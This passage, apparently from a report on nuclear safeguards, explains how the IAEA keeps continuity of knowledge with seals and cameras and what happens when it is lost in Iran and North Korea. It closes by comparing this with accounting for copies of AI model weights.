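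For some operations, this comparison has to happen almost immediately. At Finland's new plant for packing spent fuel for burial, the operator will weld canisters shut before they go underground, after which checking the contents becomes very difficult. The IAEA and the European Commission are developing a system that automatically matches declared events with recorded ones. It can notify the operator that the required data have arrived and agree, so that welding can go ahead. The first prototype is in place, and the IAEA is developing a similar system for two facilities in Japan.

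### One measure or two

The IAEA normally uses two measures for material that would be difficult to verify again, such as spent fuel in a closed cask. These can be two different types of seal, a seal and a camera, or two surveillance systems based on different techniques. They must work independently, and no single fault or act of tampering should be able to defeat both.

The benefit can be large. Suppose each device has a 2% chance of failing during the year. With one device on each of 1,000 casks, about 20 casks would lose their coverage. With two independent devices, the chance of losing both is:

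$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004, \text{ or } 0.04\%$$

This is less than one cask in 1,000. But if both devices share a power supply that has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is at least 1%, or 10 casks in 1,000. Two cameras of the same model on the same circuit are therefore a poor substitute for a camera and a seal.

A second device also makes cheating harder, because a cheater has to defeat both without leaving evidence on either. But it adds equipment and gives inspectors more data to review. A single seal is probably enough for canisters that inspectors can easily measure again.

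### Cost, intrusion and scale

The IAEA aims for a combination of measures that meets its objectives at acceptable cost while intruding as little as possible on the plant's routine work. These aims partly conflict. A metal seal is cheap to make, but someone has to visit to check it. An unattended monitor reduces visits and radiation exposure, but it is expensive and needs space in the plant.

Instead of sealing every cask in a storage hall, inspectors can use a laser curtain to detect anything that enters a defined area around the casks. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had laser curtains at five facilities in four states.

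The choice between checking seals in the field and at headquarters depends mostly on speed and labour. In 2009, inspectors removed 19,662 seals for verification and checked another 8,532 in place, about 30% of the total. The new passive seal should raise that share. But field checks require a reliable reader and enough time near the material, which may be highly radioactive.

In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Since 2009, seal verifications have fallen by about 15%, while the number of cameras has risen from 1,133. In 2023, the latest year with a figure for remote monitoring, the IAEA received data from 165 facilities. That is roughly an eighth of the facilities and other locations where it applies safeguards,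 so most sites still depend on visits.

All this equipment eventually needs replacing. In mid-2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items on its register, which had cost over €259 million and included computers and laboratory equipment. It expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than the funding it has previously received for replacements. Ordinary commercial products are not an easy way to save money, because the IAEA looked repeatedly for off-the-shelf cameras that were secure enough and could run unattended for long periods in harsh conditions, and found none it could use without costly changes.

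### Testing the equipment for weaknesses

Researchers have found that some seals can be defeated, so the IAEA has specialists look for weaknesses in a device before relying on it. It calls this a vulnerability assessment.

The vulnerability assessment belongs to the second stage of a longer approval process. In the first stage, the IAEA validates the equipment by checking that it meets its design requirements and works safely and securely. The IAEA has to validate a combination of components even when it has already approved each one. In the second stage, it decides whether to authorise the system, which means accepting that inspectors can use the results as evidence.

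In 2011 the IAEA wrote that an independent entity assessed all authorised sealing systems, and that unattended monitoring systems went through similar assessments. Its 2022 definition is looser and allows review by the IAEA itself, external experts or both. Outside reviewers seem preferable, since the people who designed or chose a seal may overlook its weaknesses.

Even a good assessment covers only the attacks that the reviewers think of and have time to try. A state may have the same type of seal on its territory for decades, and far more resources than the reviewers to study it. Approval therefore cannot be permanent, and inspectors still need to look for signs of tampering at each visit. If someone compromises a security-critical component, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the information from that equipment, and its rules prevent inspectors from using the equipment for independent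 measurements or observations in their safeguards conclusions.

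## What inspectors conclude when continuity is lost

A broken seal shows that its wire or body gave way, but not that anyone took the material. The IAEA treats a broken seal as a reason to measure the material again, and the new measurement settles whether any is missing. Richter (2008) makes the same distinction in *Containment and Surveillance*, explaining that seals and cameras are there to register anomalies, rather than diversions, while inspectors are away.

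### From the broken seal to the measurement

Suppose a forklift in the plutonium vault snaps the seal wire on a canister. Unless the state and the IAEA have agreed otherwise, the IAEA must hear about it by the fastest means available. The same applies if staff break a seal in an emergency, or expect that they may have to. It makes sense for the operator to leave the canister and the pieces of the seal where they are, since the break in the wire is evidence too. If inspectors can't measure the canister straight away, they can attach a new seal until they can, but it covers only the time after they attach it.

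Inspectors then turn to the records. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. It allows inspectors to examine the operator's records and make independent measurements, and it requires those records to describe what staff did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss. If a camera covered the canister throughout and its footage shows only the forklift, inspectors may not need to measure anything. If nothing else covered the canister, they have to re-verify it, which means measuring the material again because continuity of knowledge has been lost or is in doubt.

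A camera may fail without any sign of tampering. In that case, the failure's seriousness depends on how long the gap in surveillance lasted. A gap too short for anyone to move a cask out of view hardly matters, but a week-long gap is about as serious as a broken seal. Refused access is worse than either because inspectors can't do the checks needed to restore continuity of knowledge.

Re-verification shows that the plutonium is in the canister now, but not that it was there last month. An operator could have emptied the canister and refilled it with plutonium borrowed from another plant, which is why the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at the same time. If the plutonium was not borrowed, the present contents are nearly all that matters, because plutonium in the canister cannot also be in a weapon.

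### Discrepancies and anomalies

A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between those records, the state's reports, and what inspectors observed or their devices detected. One example is a broken seal that the operator did not log. If nobody can satisfactorily explain the discrepancy, the IAEA may determine that declared material is "unaccountably missing".

An anomaly is an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or some other problem that keeps the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about the state. The IAEA gives these examples of possible anomalies:

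- The state denies or restricts access to places or information that the IAEA has a right to see.
- The operator changes the plant's design or operating conditions in a way that matters for safeguards, and nobody reports it.
- The material balance shows a significant inventory difference.
- Record-keeping or reporting departs significantly from the agreed system.
- The operator does not follow agreed measurement standards or sampling methods.
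- There is evidence of tampering with IAEA equipment, including seals and cameras.
- A question or inconsistency remains after the IAEA has followed it up.
- The IAEA cannot reach a safeguards objective in the state, regardless of the reason.

An anomaly can result from a war or a fault in the IAEA's own equipment, so identifying one does not amount to accusing a state of wrongdoing. The IAEA reported having "lost continuity of knowledge" of material at Iranian sites after Israeli and US strikes in June 2025, according to the Associated Press article *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

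Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, defines a discrepancy slightly differently, as an inconsistency that people can readily resolve. The two definitions probably give similar results in practice, because the IAEA lists a question that stays open after follow-up as a possible anomaly.

### Three broken seals in a store of 200

Suppose inspectors return to the vault of 200 canisters, each declared to hold 2 kg of plutonium, and find the seals broken on three of them. Those three should hold 6 kg in total. That is less than a significant quantity, but someone could combine it with plutonium from elsewhere, so inspectors cannot dismiss the possible loss.

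The inspectors measure all three canisters, because sampling would not reduce the number of measurements in such a small group. For a 90% chance of detecting a single emptied canister among three, the IAEA's sampling formula gives a sample size of 2.7, which rounds up to three.

Inspectors look for three sizes of shortfall, which the IAEA calls defects. In a gross defect all or most of the material is missing, in a partial defect some fraction is missing, and in a bias defect only a small fraction is. Suppose their instrument has a standard deviation of 2%, or 40 g per canister, and gives readings of 1.97, 2.03 and 1.99 kg. Each is within two standard deviations of the declared 2 kg. The total is 5.99 kg, and if the errors are independent its standard deviation is:

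$$40\ \text{g} \times \sqrt{3} \approx 69\ \text{g}$$

The apparent loss is 10 g, give or take about 140 g, so inspectors can be fairly confident that no more than about 150 g is missing. If that is too much, they can send samples for laboratory analysis. They also need to check the composition of the plutonium, in case someone has swapped it for material of a different quality.

The other 197 canisters need no new measurement if their seals, wires and surfaces pass inspection and the three breaks have an innocent explanation. If someone cut the wires deliberately, inspectors have to consider whether the same person opened other canisters and fitted convincing replacement seals. They might then measure a random sample of the 197. If the first three canisters are full, a diverter would have to empty four others to get 8 kg, and inspectors would have to measure 87 for a 90% chance of finding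 at least one of the four. If the first three are empty, one more canister completes a significant quantity, and inspectors would have to measure 178 for the same chance of finding it, so they may as well measure all 197.

The IAEA usually sends the state a statement within 60 days of an inspection, covering what inspectors did, what they found, and whether they have resolved any discrepancies. In this case it might read as follows:

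| What inspectors find | What they can report |
|---|---|
| Three full canisters, and camera images of a forklift snapping the wires | Contents match the declaration within measurement error; discrepancy resolved |
| Three full canisters, but cut wires that nobody can explain | Contents match; possible tampering still under investigation |
| One canister with only 1 kg | A defect of about 1 kg; explanation and further measurements needed |
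| An operator who will not let them measure | Contents not verified; denial of access is a possible anomaly |

None of these results is enough to report a diversion. Even the half-empty canister might turn out to be a labelling mistake. Inspectors can report that the three canisters contain the right amount of plutonium, but not that they stayed closed. This statement is preliminary. A second one follows the yearly stocktake and includes the material unaccounted for (MUF) for the whole material balance area.

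### Special reports and special inspections

Paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to report two kinds of serious incident "without delay" in a special report, instead of waiting for the normal accounting reports. The first is an unusual incident that leads the state to believe it has lost, or may have lost, more than an agreed amount of material. The second is an unexpected change in the containment that makes unauthorised removal possible. If a storm tore a hole in the vault wall, the state would have to report it even if every canister were still in place.

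Inspectors can normally measure the canisters in the vault during a routine inspection, for which the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice when a sealed store holds plutonium. But on a routine inspection they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see only the required records, so they may need a special inspection if the evidence points to a workshop next door. Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection to verify a special report, or when the information from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for the IAEA to do its job.

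Under paragraph 77, however, inspectors need the state's agreement for any extra access, including to the workshop, and the state and the IAEA must consult immediately. If they disagree, the question can go to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the IAEA, and then to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Arbitration could easily take longer than turning plutonium oxide into metal parts. Paragraph 18 therefore lets the Board call on the state to act without delay, even during a dispute, if the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent".

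If the state still refuses, the IAEA cannot force its way in. But Carlson argues that blocking a special inspection, or ignoring an urgent call from the Board, breaches the agreement seriously enough to justify a finding of non-compliance, without the Board having to decide whether any material is missing. He makes an exception for a state that has reasonable grounds to close a site temporarily, such as a major safety problem. In that case the two sides must promptly arrange another way for the IAEA to do its work. By mid-2022, no state had used this provision.

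### "Not able to verify"

Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

To find diversion, the Board needs evidence that material went to a forbidden or unknown purpose. It could make that finding if inspectors traced plutonium from an empty canister to a weapons laboratory. A finding under paragraph 19 requires only that there is too little evidence to rule diversion out. If the state sealed off the vault and let nobody in, for example, the IAEA would be unable to verify that the canisters were all full, though they might be.

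According to Carlson, who relies on a 1984 review of the negotiations by US participants, the drafters chose this wording deliberately. They thought it unlikely that the IAEA could ever prove diversion in a real case, and they wanted the Board to be able to act if suspicion remained after the IAEA had done what it could.

It is less clear how much suspicion the Board needs. In an early explanation of safeguards, the IAEA wrote that the inability to verify could be "owing to technical or other circumstances". Taken literally, that could include a failed camera. Carlson reads the paragraph as covering only cases of sufficient suspicion. He argues that the related phrase "purposes unknown" does not let the Board treat its own ignorance as proof, and that the evidence must make diversion more likely than not.

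The narrower reading seems more workable, because otherwise an equipment fault could lead to a cooperative state being reported to the Security Council. The drafters also wanted to protect states from "trivial" complaints. Paragraph 19 requires the Board to consider how much assurance the safeguards measures provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If a camera failed for a week and inspectors then found every canister full, few questions would remain.

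The opposite worry is that a state can benefit from destroying evidence if the standard of proof is high. Carlson mostly addresses this by treating refusal as a breach in its own right. The hardest case is probably one where the evidence is gone, the state is cooperating, and nobody can show who was at fault.

Much of the burden of clearing up a gap falls on the state, because it controls the buildings and can order the operator to produce records or staff. Without that help, the IAEA cannot show that nothing has happened. Carlson presumes that a state's failure to declare material may be part of a diversion, so the state has to satisfy the IAEA that it is not. A state that passes up its chance to reassure the Board gives the Board another reason to act. The state also cannot take a paragraph 19 finding to arbitration.

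States can meet this burden. The Board considered undeclared nuclear material or activities in South Korea in 2004 and in Egypt between 2005 and 2008. It regarded both cases as very serious but did not find non-compliance in either. Carlson says poor training, weak oversight and misunderstandings were evident in both. By 2022 the Board had made non-compliance findings against six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

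Even the meaning of "non-compliance" is unsettled. Carlson limits it to a material breach, one that bears on the purpose of the agreement. The IAEA's 2022 definition covers any violation of a state's obligations under its agreement but has no legal status.

### When nobody can measure again

All of this assumes that inspectors can eventually reach and measure the material, which they will not be able to do with spent fuel in a closed geological repository. The IAEA's last chance to observe the fuel assemblies is at the encapsulation plant, where the operator packs them into disposal canisters. In *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, Finch, Chernikova and colleagues describe the result as an "unprecedented reliance" on continuity of knowledge.

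Richter notes that much nuclear material already sits in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for periodic stocktaking, so the problem is not entirely new. He adds that without quantitative measurements at a facility, nobody can calculate a probability of detecting diversion there. But someone could still open a cask if the question were important enough.

Small failure rates matter more when there is no remedy. Suppose a repository takes 5,000 canisters, and each passes through four stages: encapsulation, transport, temporary storage and emplacement. If a single device watches each stage and has a 0.1% chance of leaving a gap, the expected number of gaps is:

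$$5{,}000 \times 4 \times 0.001 = 20$$

That would mean 20 extra measurements in a vault, or 20 permanent gaps in a closed repository. With two fully independent devices at each stage, the expected number falls to 0.02.

Finch and colleagues therefore recommend several independent measures at every access point to the repository, and suggest that transport casks may need two independent seals. No single method is enough underground. A shielded cask blocks much of the radiation that a detector would measure, and the fuel emits less as it ages. Someone could also hide a canister in rock debris leaving the tunnels. Weighing vehicles at the exit might reveal a canister that a radiation detector had missed, and paired detectors could show which way a radioactive load was moving.

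Inspectors also need to know that the canister going underground is the one that left the plant. Engraving a number on the outside could start corrosion in a canister meant to stay buried. Weight and radiation may not distinguish canisters, because the operator is likely to load them as similarly as possible. One method under development uses ultrasound to read a pattern of cuts inside the copper lid, together with the random flow of copper in the weld. A reading should take about five minutes.

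The automatic matching system planned for Finland's encapsulation plant is meant to catch gaps while there is still time to fix them. If it reveals a failed camera before the operator welds the canister shut, inspectors can still examine the fuel. After that, they might have to ask the operator to cut the canister open.

After closure, the surrounding rock becomes the containment. It has no sharp boundary for inspectors to watch, so the state has to declare a restricted zone where nobody may excavate, and the IAEA has to look for signs of digging. Evidence that nobody has dug there would help to show that the canisters are still underground. It could not make up for a gap in inspectors' knowledge from before the burial, when someone might have removed fuel from a canister or swapped it for a dummy.

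## Iran and North Korea: what was lost and what could be recovered

Inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge over large parts of the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. They can remeasure existing stocks of material if they can find them, but they may never be able to establish what a workshop or reactor produced while nobody was watching.

### Iran's centrifuge production

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tube called a rotor. In some designs, the rotor is made of several sections joined by flexible bellows. Anyone who knows how many rotors and bellows a country has made can estimate how many centrifuges it could have. But these parts are not nuclear material, so ordinary accountancy does not cover them.

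The IAEA monitored their production under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers. This included containment and surveillance where Iran made the parts, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA also tracked Iran's heavy water, which some reactors use, and its uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for uranium hexafluoride.

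The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. To limit the damage, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the monitoring equipment would keep running, with the recordings stored under seal in Iran. Inspectors could service the equipment every three months but could not see what it had recorded. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would review the recordings and recover continuity of knowledge.

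The first serious gap came at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. On 23 June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the IAEA's cameras there, and Iran took them down. Iran did not let inspectors examine them until 4 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. BNN Bloomberg (2021), citing an IAEA document, reported that one of the four cameras was destroyed, another was badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. The IAEA could not install replacements until December and could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

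After that, full recovery was impossible, but the IAEA could still have used the surviving recordings to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the evidence.

In June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the JCPOA equipment because its safeguards agreement did not require it. Over three days, inspectors took out 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter at the heavy water plant, and stored everything on site under seal. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that the removal did not include about 40 other cameras covered by the safeguards agreement.

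The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), issued on 9 June, said that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. Presumably a workshop can make only a limited number of rotors in that time, so the uncertainty would stay small.

By early September, more than 12 weeks had passed. The IAEA then set out what rebuilding its knowledge would take:

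- Iran would have to hand over all the related records, and the IAEA would have to confirm that they were consistent.
- The IAEA would have to apply additional safeguards measures, including wider access to information and places.
- It would also have to establish whether the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate.

Even if all of this went well, "considerable challenges would remain" in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water with the situation before February 2021.

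The difficulty is similar to closing a material balance when only the operator knows what came in. Suppose Iran had 10,000 centrifuges when access ended. It later declares that it has built 12,000 and scrapped 2,000, and it shows inspectors 20,000:

$$10{,}000 + 12{,}000 - 2{,}000 - 20{,}000 = 0$$

The balance closes perfectly, but it would also close if Iran had built 13,000 and left 1,000 hidden ones out of the declaration, so counting the 20,000 more carefully would not help. Records of raw material purchases, such as the carbon fibre in some rotors, might set an upper limit on production, but Iran holds most of those records too.

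The IAEA had earlier described this as a challenge, but by September 2025 it wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" that knowledge.

Inspectors kept visiting Iran's three operating enrichment plants until shortly before the attacks of June 2025, when those plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. But the inspectors could not establish how many more Iran had made and put somewhere else.

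### Iran's enriched uranium

The IAEA knew much more about the uranium. Its inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot plant at Natanz the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June. The IAEA later estimated the stock on that date from information Iran had provided, its verification work up to 12 June, and the past performance of the plants.

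The total was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 9,040.5 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride. The most worrying part was 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% uranium-235, because the 90% that is usual for weapons is only a short technical step further. At 25 kg of uranium-235 per significant quantity, that comes to:

$$\frac{440.9\ \text{kg} \times 0.60}{25\ \text{kg}} \approx 10.6\ \text{significant quantities}$$

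The same calculation for all the uranium hexafluoride gives the figures below, which are upper limits because the IAEA states each enrichment level as "up to" a given percentage.

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |

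The 60% material makes up less than 5% of the uranium by weight but well over half of the significant quantities. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of 60% material, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The unverified 8 kg contains at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

The IAEA had a good measurement of the material but then lost track of where it was. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer from a safeguarded facility. Iran has not reported on the material since.

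The IAEA itself stopped inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. The attacks ended on 24 June. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which says the law cannot suspend the safeguards agreement. From then on, Iran's refusal to cooperate limited inspections at least as much as the danger did.

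The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. According to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency told Iran on 30 July that verification was overdue. In August it asked for special reports on the enriched uranium at the damaged facilities. Iran offered to submit one within a month of finalising a new arrangement with the IAEA. The two sides would then negotiate access.

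### The Cairo agreement and the attacks of 2026

On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It covered all declared facilities and nuclear material, and Iran agreed to report on the damaged sites. Later that month, UN Security Council resolutions that require Iran to suspend enrichment came back into force. On 20 November, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for regular reports on Iran's compliance with the resolutions, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

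Under the agreement, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once by late February 2026, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). But they had not entered any of the bombed facilities, where most of the concern lay.

The IAEA had only satellite images of those sites. The images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The vehicles might have been there to remove uranium, clear rubble or strengthen the entrance. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels on 6 February, and Iran replied that attacks had made normal safeguards untenable.

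On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, including some nuclear sites, and the IAEA once more stopped its work in Iran. Since then its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so the IAEA can learn little from these visits about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It still gave an estimate, but only for 13 June 2025.

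By the September report, Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility since the June report, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years (Murphy 2026, Reuters). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

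The legal basis for this dates from before the IAEA lost track of the uranium. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate on undeclared material and activities. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The four governments say the Board had to report the non-compliance, and delayed doing so for more than a year to give Iran time. The September resolution also referred to one from June 2026, which called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

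In its next report to member states, circulated on 13 November 2026, the IAEA again called the lack of information a proliferation concern but said it was ready to return at short notice (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). By then, inspectors had gone 17 months without verifying material they would normally check every month. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

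### Why Iran withholds access

Iran's main reason for not accepting normal safeguards is the threat of attack. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that such safeguards would conflict with its essential security interests. It wrote that the conditions for further cooperation would exist if the threats ended. In November it added that talks on inspections could not resume while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities.

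Iran is also worried about confidentiality. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the IAEA that nobody should disclose or exploit what the agency learns. Iran rejects the revived Security Council resolutions as void, but says it is firmly committed to resuming its safeguards obligations once legal and practical conditions allow.

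The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. But Grossi told Iran that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. According to the IAEA, as cited by the four governments in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), no current technical or nuclear safety reason prevents access to the damaged sites. This does not mean that inspectors would be safe from another attack.

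Iran's fear of revealing where its uranium is does not seem unreasonable, since an attacker could use the same information. That fear may explain the gap in the IAEA's knowledge, but it does not help the agency fill it. A state hiding uranium from bombers looks much the same from outside as one hiding it to make a weapon.

### Measuring the uranium again

If Iran let inspectors in, they could re-verify the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. Finding about 440.9 kg enriched to 60% would account for the most important part of the stock, even if inspectors didn't know where it had been since June 2025.

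A smaller figure would be harder to interpret. If inspectors found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Bombing might have burst some cylinders, in which case the gas would have reacted with moisture in the air and left uranium compounds on walls and rubble. Inspectors could look for these deposits, but measuring them would probably be at least as hard as measuring powder stuck inside a fuel plant. They might have to judge whether the missing uranium was destroyed or hidden using measurements with a large margin of error.

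The estimate of 440.9 kg gives Iran's stock on a particular day. If Iran has enriched more uranium since then, inspectors could find all 440.9 kg and still miss some. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching because of the damage to its plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA cannot confirm this because it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has or where they all are.

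Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began first. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

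In its September 2025 report, the IAEA wrote that the loss of continuity over uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of the centrifuges. It is probably right to treat the two losses differently, although a missing production history also makes it harder to know whether a recovered stock is complete.

### North Korea's plutonium

In Iran, inspectors lost a good starting measurement. In North Korea they never had one.

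North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May the country gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from the spent fuel of a small reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process, and by July they could see that the samples did not match the declaration.

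Samples can reveal this because plutonium retains some evidence of its history. Its mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. After separation, one isotope slowly decays into americium, which helps to date the separation. Plutonium and waste from a single batch of fuel should therefore give consistent results. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium was inconsistent with the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste were inconsistent with a single round of separation.

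The IAEA concluded that North Korea might have more plutonium than it had declared, "grams or kilograms". That range runs from a laboratory sample to enough for a bomb. To narrow it, inspectors asked to take samples at two sites they believed held nuclear waste. They had briefly seen one of the sites, a building under military control, but not its underground level. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used third-party information.

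In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused that too. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

North Korea then allowed inspectors to maintain their seals and cameras but not to carry out full inspections, an arrangement it called "continuity of safeguards". The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) recounts that by December 1993, Director General Hans Blix had told the Board that such limited work could no longer provide meaningful assurance. Seals and cameras could not show whether the 1992 declaration had been complete.

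### The unloading of the reactor in 1994

The best remaining evidence was inside the Yongbyon reactor, which had started up in 1986. North Korea said the reactor still held its first load of fuel, which would mean that no whole earlier load had been secretly reprocessed. If the claim was false, North Korea might have removed the original fuel and separated plutonium from it.

The IAEA proposed unloading the fuel in a way that would let inspectors check the core's history. A fuel rod's radiation depends on how long it was in the reactor and where it sat, because neutron intensity varies across the core. Measurements of rods from known positions could therefore have shown whether the radiation pattern was consistent with eight years of operation.

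In May 1994, North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel in a way that prevented this. Inspectors could still count and seal the spent fuel rods, but they could no longer carry out the checks that might have clarified how the reactor had been operated before. In June, the Board concluded that North Korea's actions were preventing the IAEA from finding out whether material had been diverted in past years.

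This is perhaps the clearest example of how a stock can remain intact while the evidence of its history is lost. Destroying that evidence did not require removing any fuel from the site, and a count of the rods alone would have shown none missing.

### Seals and cameras removed in 2002 and 2009

The crisis eased in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities and the United States arranged for it to receive two modern reactors. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously to verify the freeze. From then on, they could say a good deal about the frozen facilities, but still very little about the plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

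The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea, at first about preserving the relevant information. In September 2000 it estimated that verifying the initial report would take three to four years. North Korea would not discuss the programme of work.

The freeze also covered only certain facilities. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had acknowledged a separate programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Oil deliveries under the agreement stopped, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave.

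Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a new shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Before leaving, they removed their seals and switched off their cameras. The IAEA said in a 2022 report, quoted by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, that it had not had access to any location in North Korea since then. It now follows the programme mostly through satellite images and public information.

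If inspectors ever return to North Korea, they could measure whatever plutonium the country shows them. To judge whether that was all of it, they would need to know how much the reactor had made over its lifetime and how much the country had used in nuclear tests or lost in processing. Neutrons change the trace elements in a reactor's graphite, so samples from the core might still allow a rough estimate of its total output, but they would not show where the plutonium went.

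A centrifuge workshop leaves much weaker evidence of its total production than a reactor does, and copying a file can leave the original unchanged. The chance of recovering a lost history therefore depends on whether the activity left traces and whether the suspected party has had an opportunity to remove them.

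## Whether a file that can be copied can be accounted for

Nuclear accountancy depends on the conservation of matter. Theft reduces the stock, so an accurate enough inventory will show the shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a thief could take a developer's most valuable model without changing any figure in its records, even if those records were perfect.

### A material balance for weights

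Suppose a developer treats each complete copy of a model as one item, like a sealed canister. Its equivalent of a material balance area is an enclave, a bounded set of machines where the weights are allowed to exist in usable form. Its ledger lists the copies the developer has authorised. Staff record each new copy as an addition and each deletion as a removal, and once a year they search the enclave and count the copies they find.

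The table applies the usual balance to a plutonium vault and to this enclave, ignoring measurement error.

| | Vault, no theft (kg) | Vault, 8 kg stolen (kg) | Enclave, no theft (copies) | Enclave, one copy stolen (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 400 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded additions | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Recorded removals | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Book inventory | 408 | 408 | 42 | 42 |
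| Found at the stocktake | 408 | 400 | 42 | 42 |
| MUF | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

For the weights, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero whether or not someone steals a copy, and counting more carefully would not help. The thief makes an unrecorded copy and then removes it, also unrecorded, so the two omissions cancel out. Iran's centrifuge account has a similar weakness, because it would still balance if Iran had built 1,000 extra machines and hidden them. But building centrifuges takes a workshop, raw materials and time, whereas anyone who can read a weight file can usually copy it with an ordinary command.

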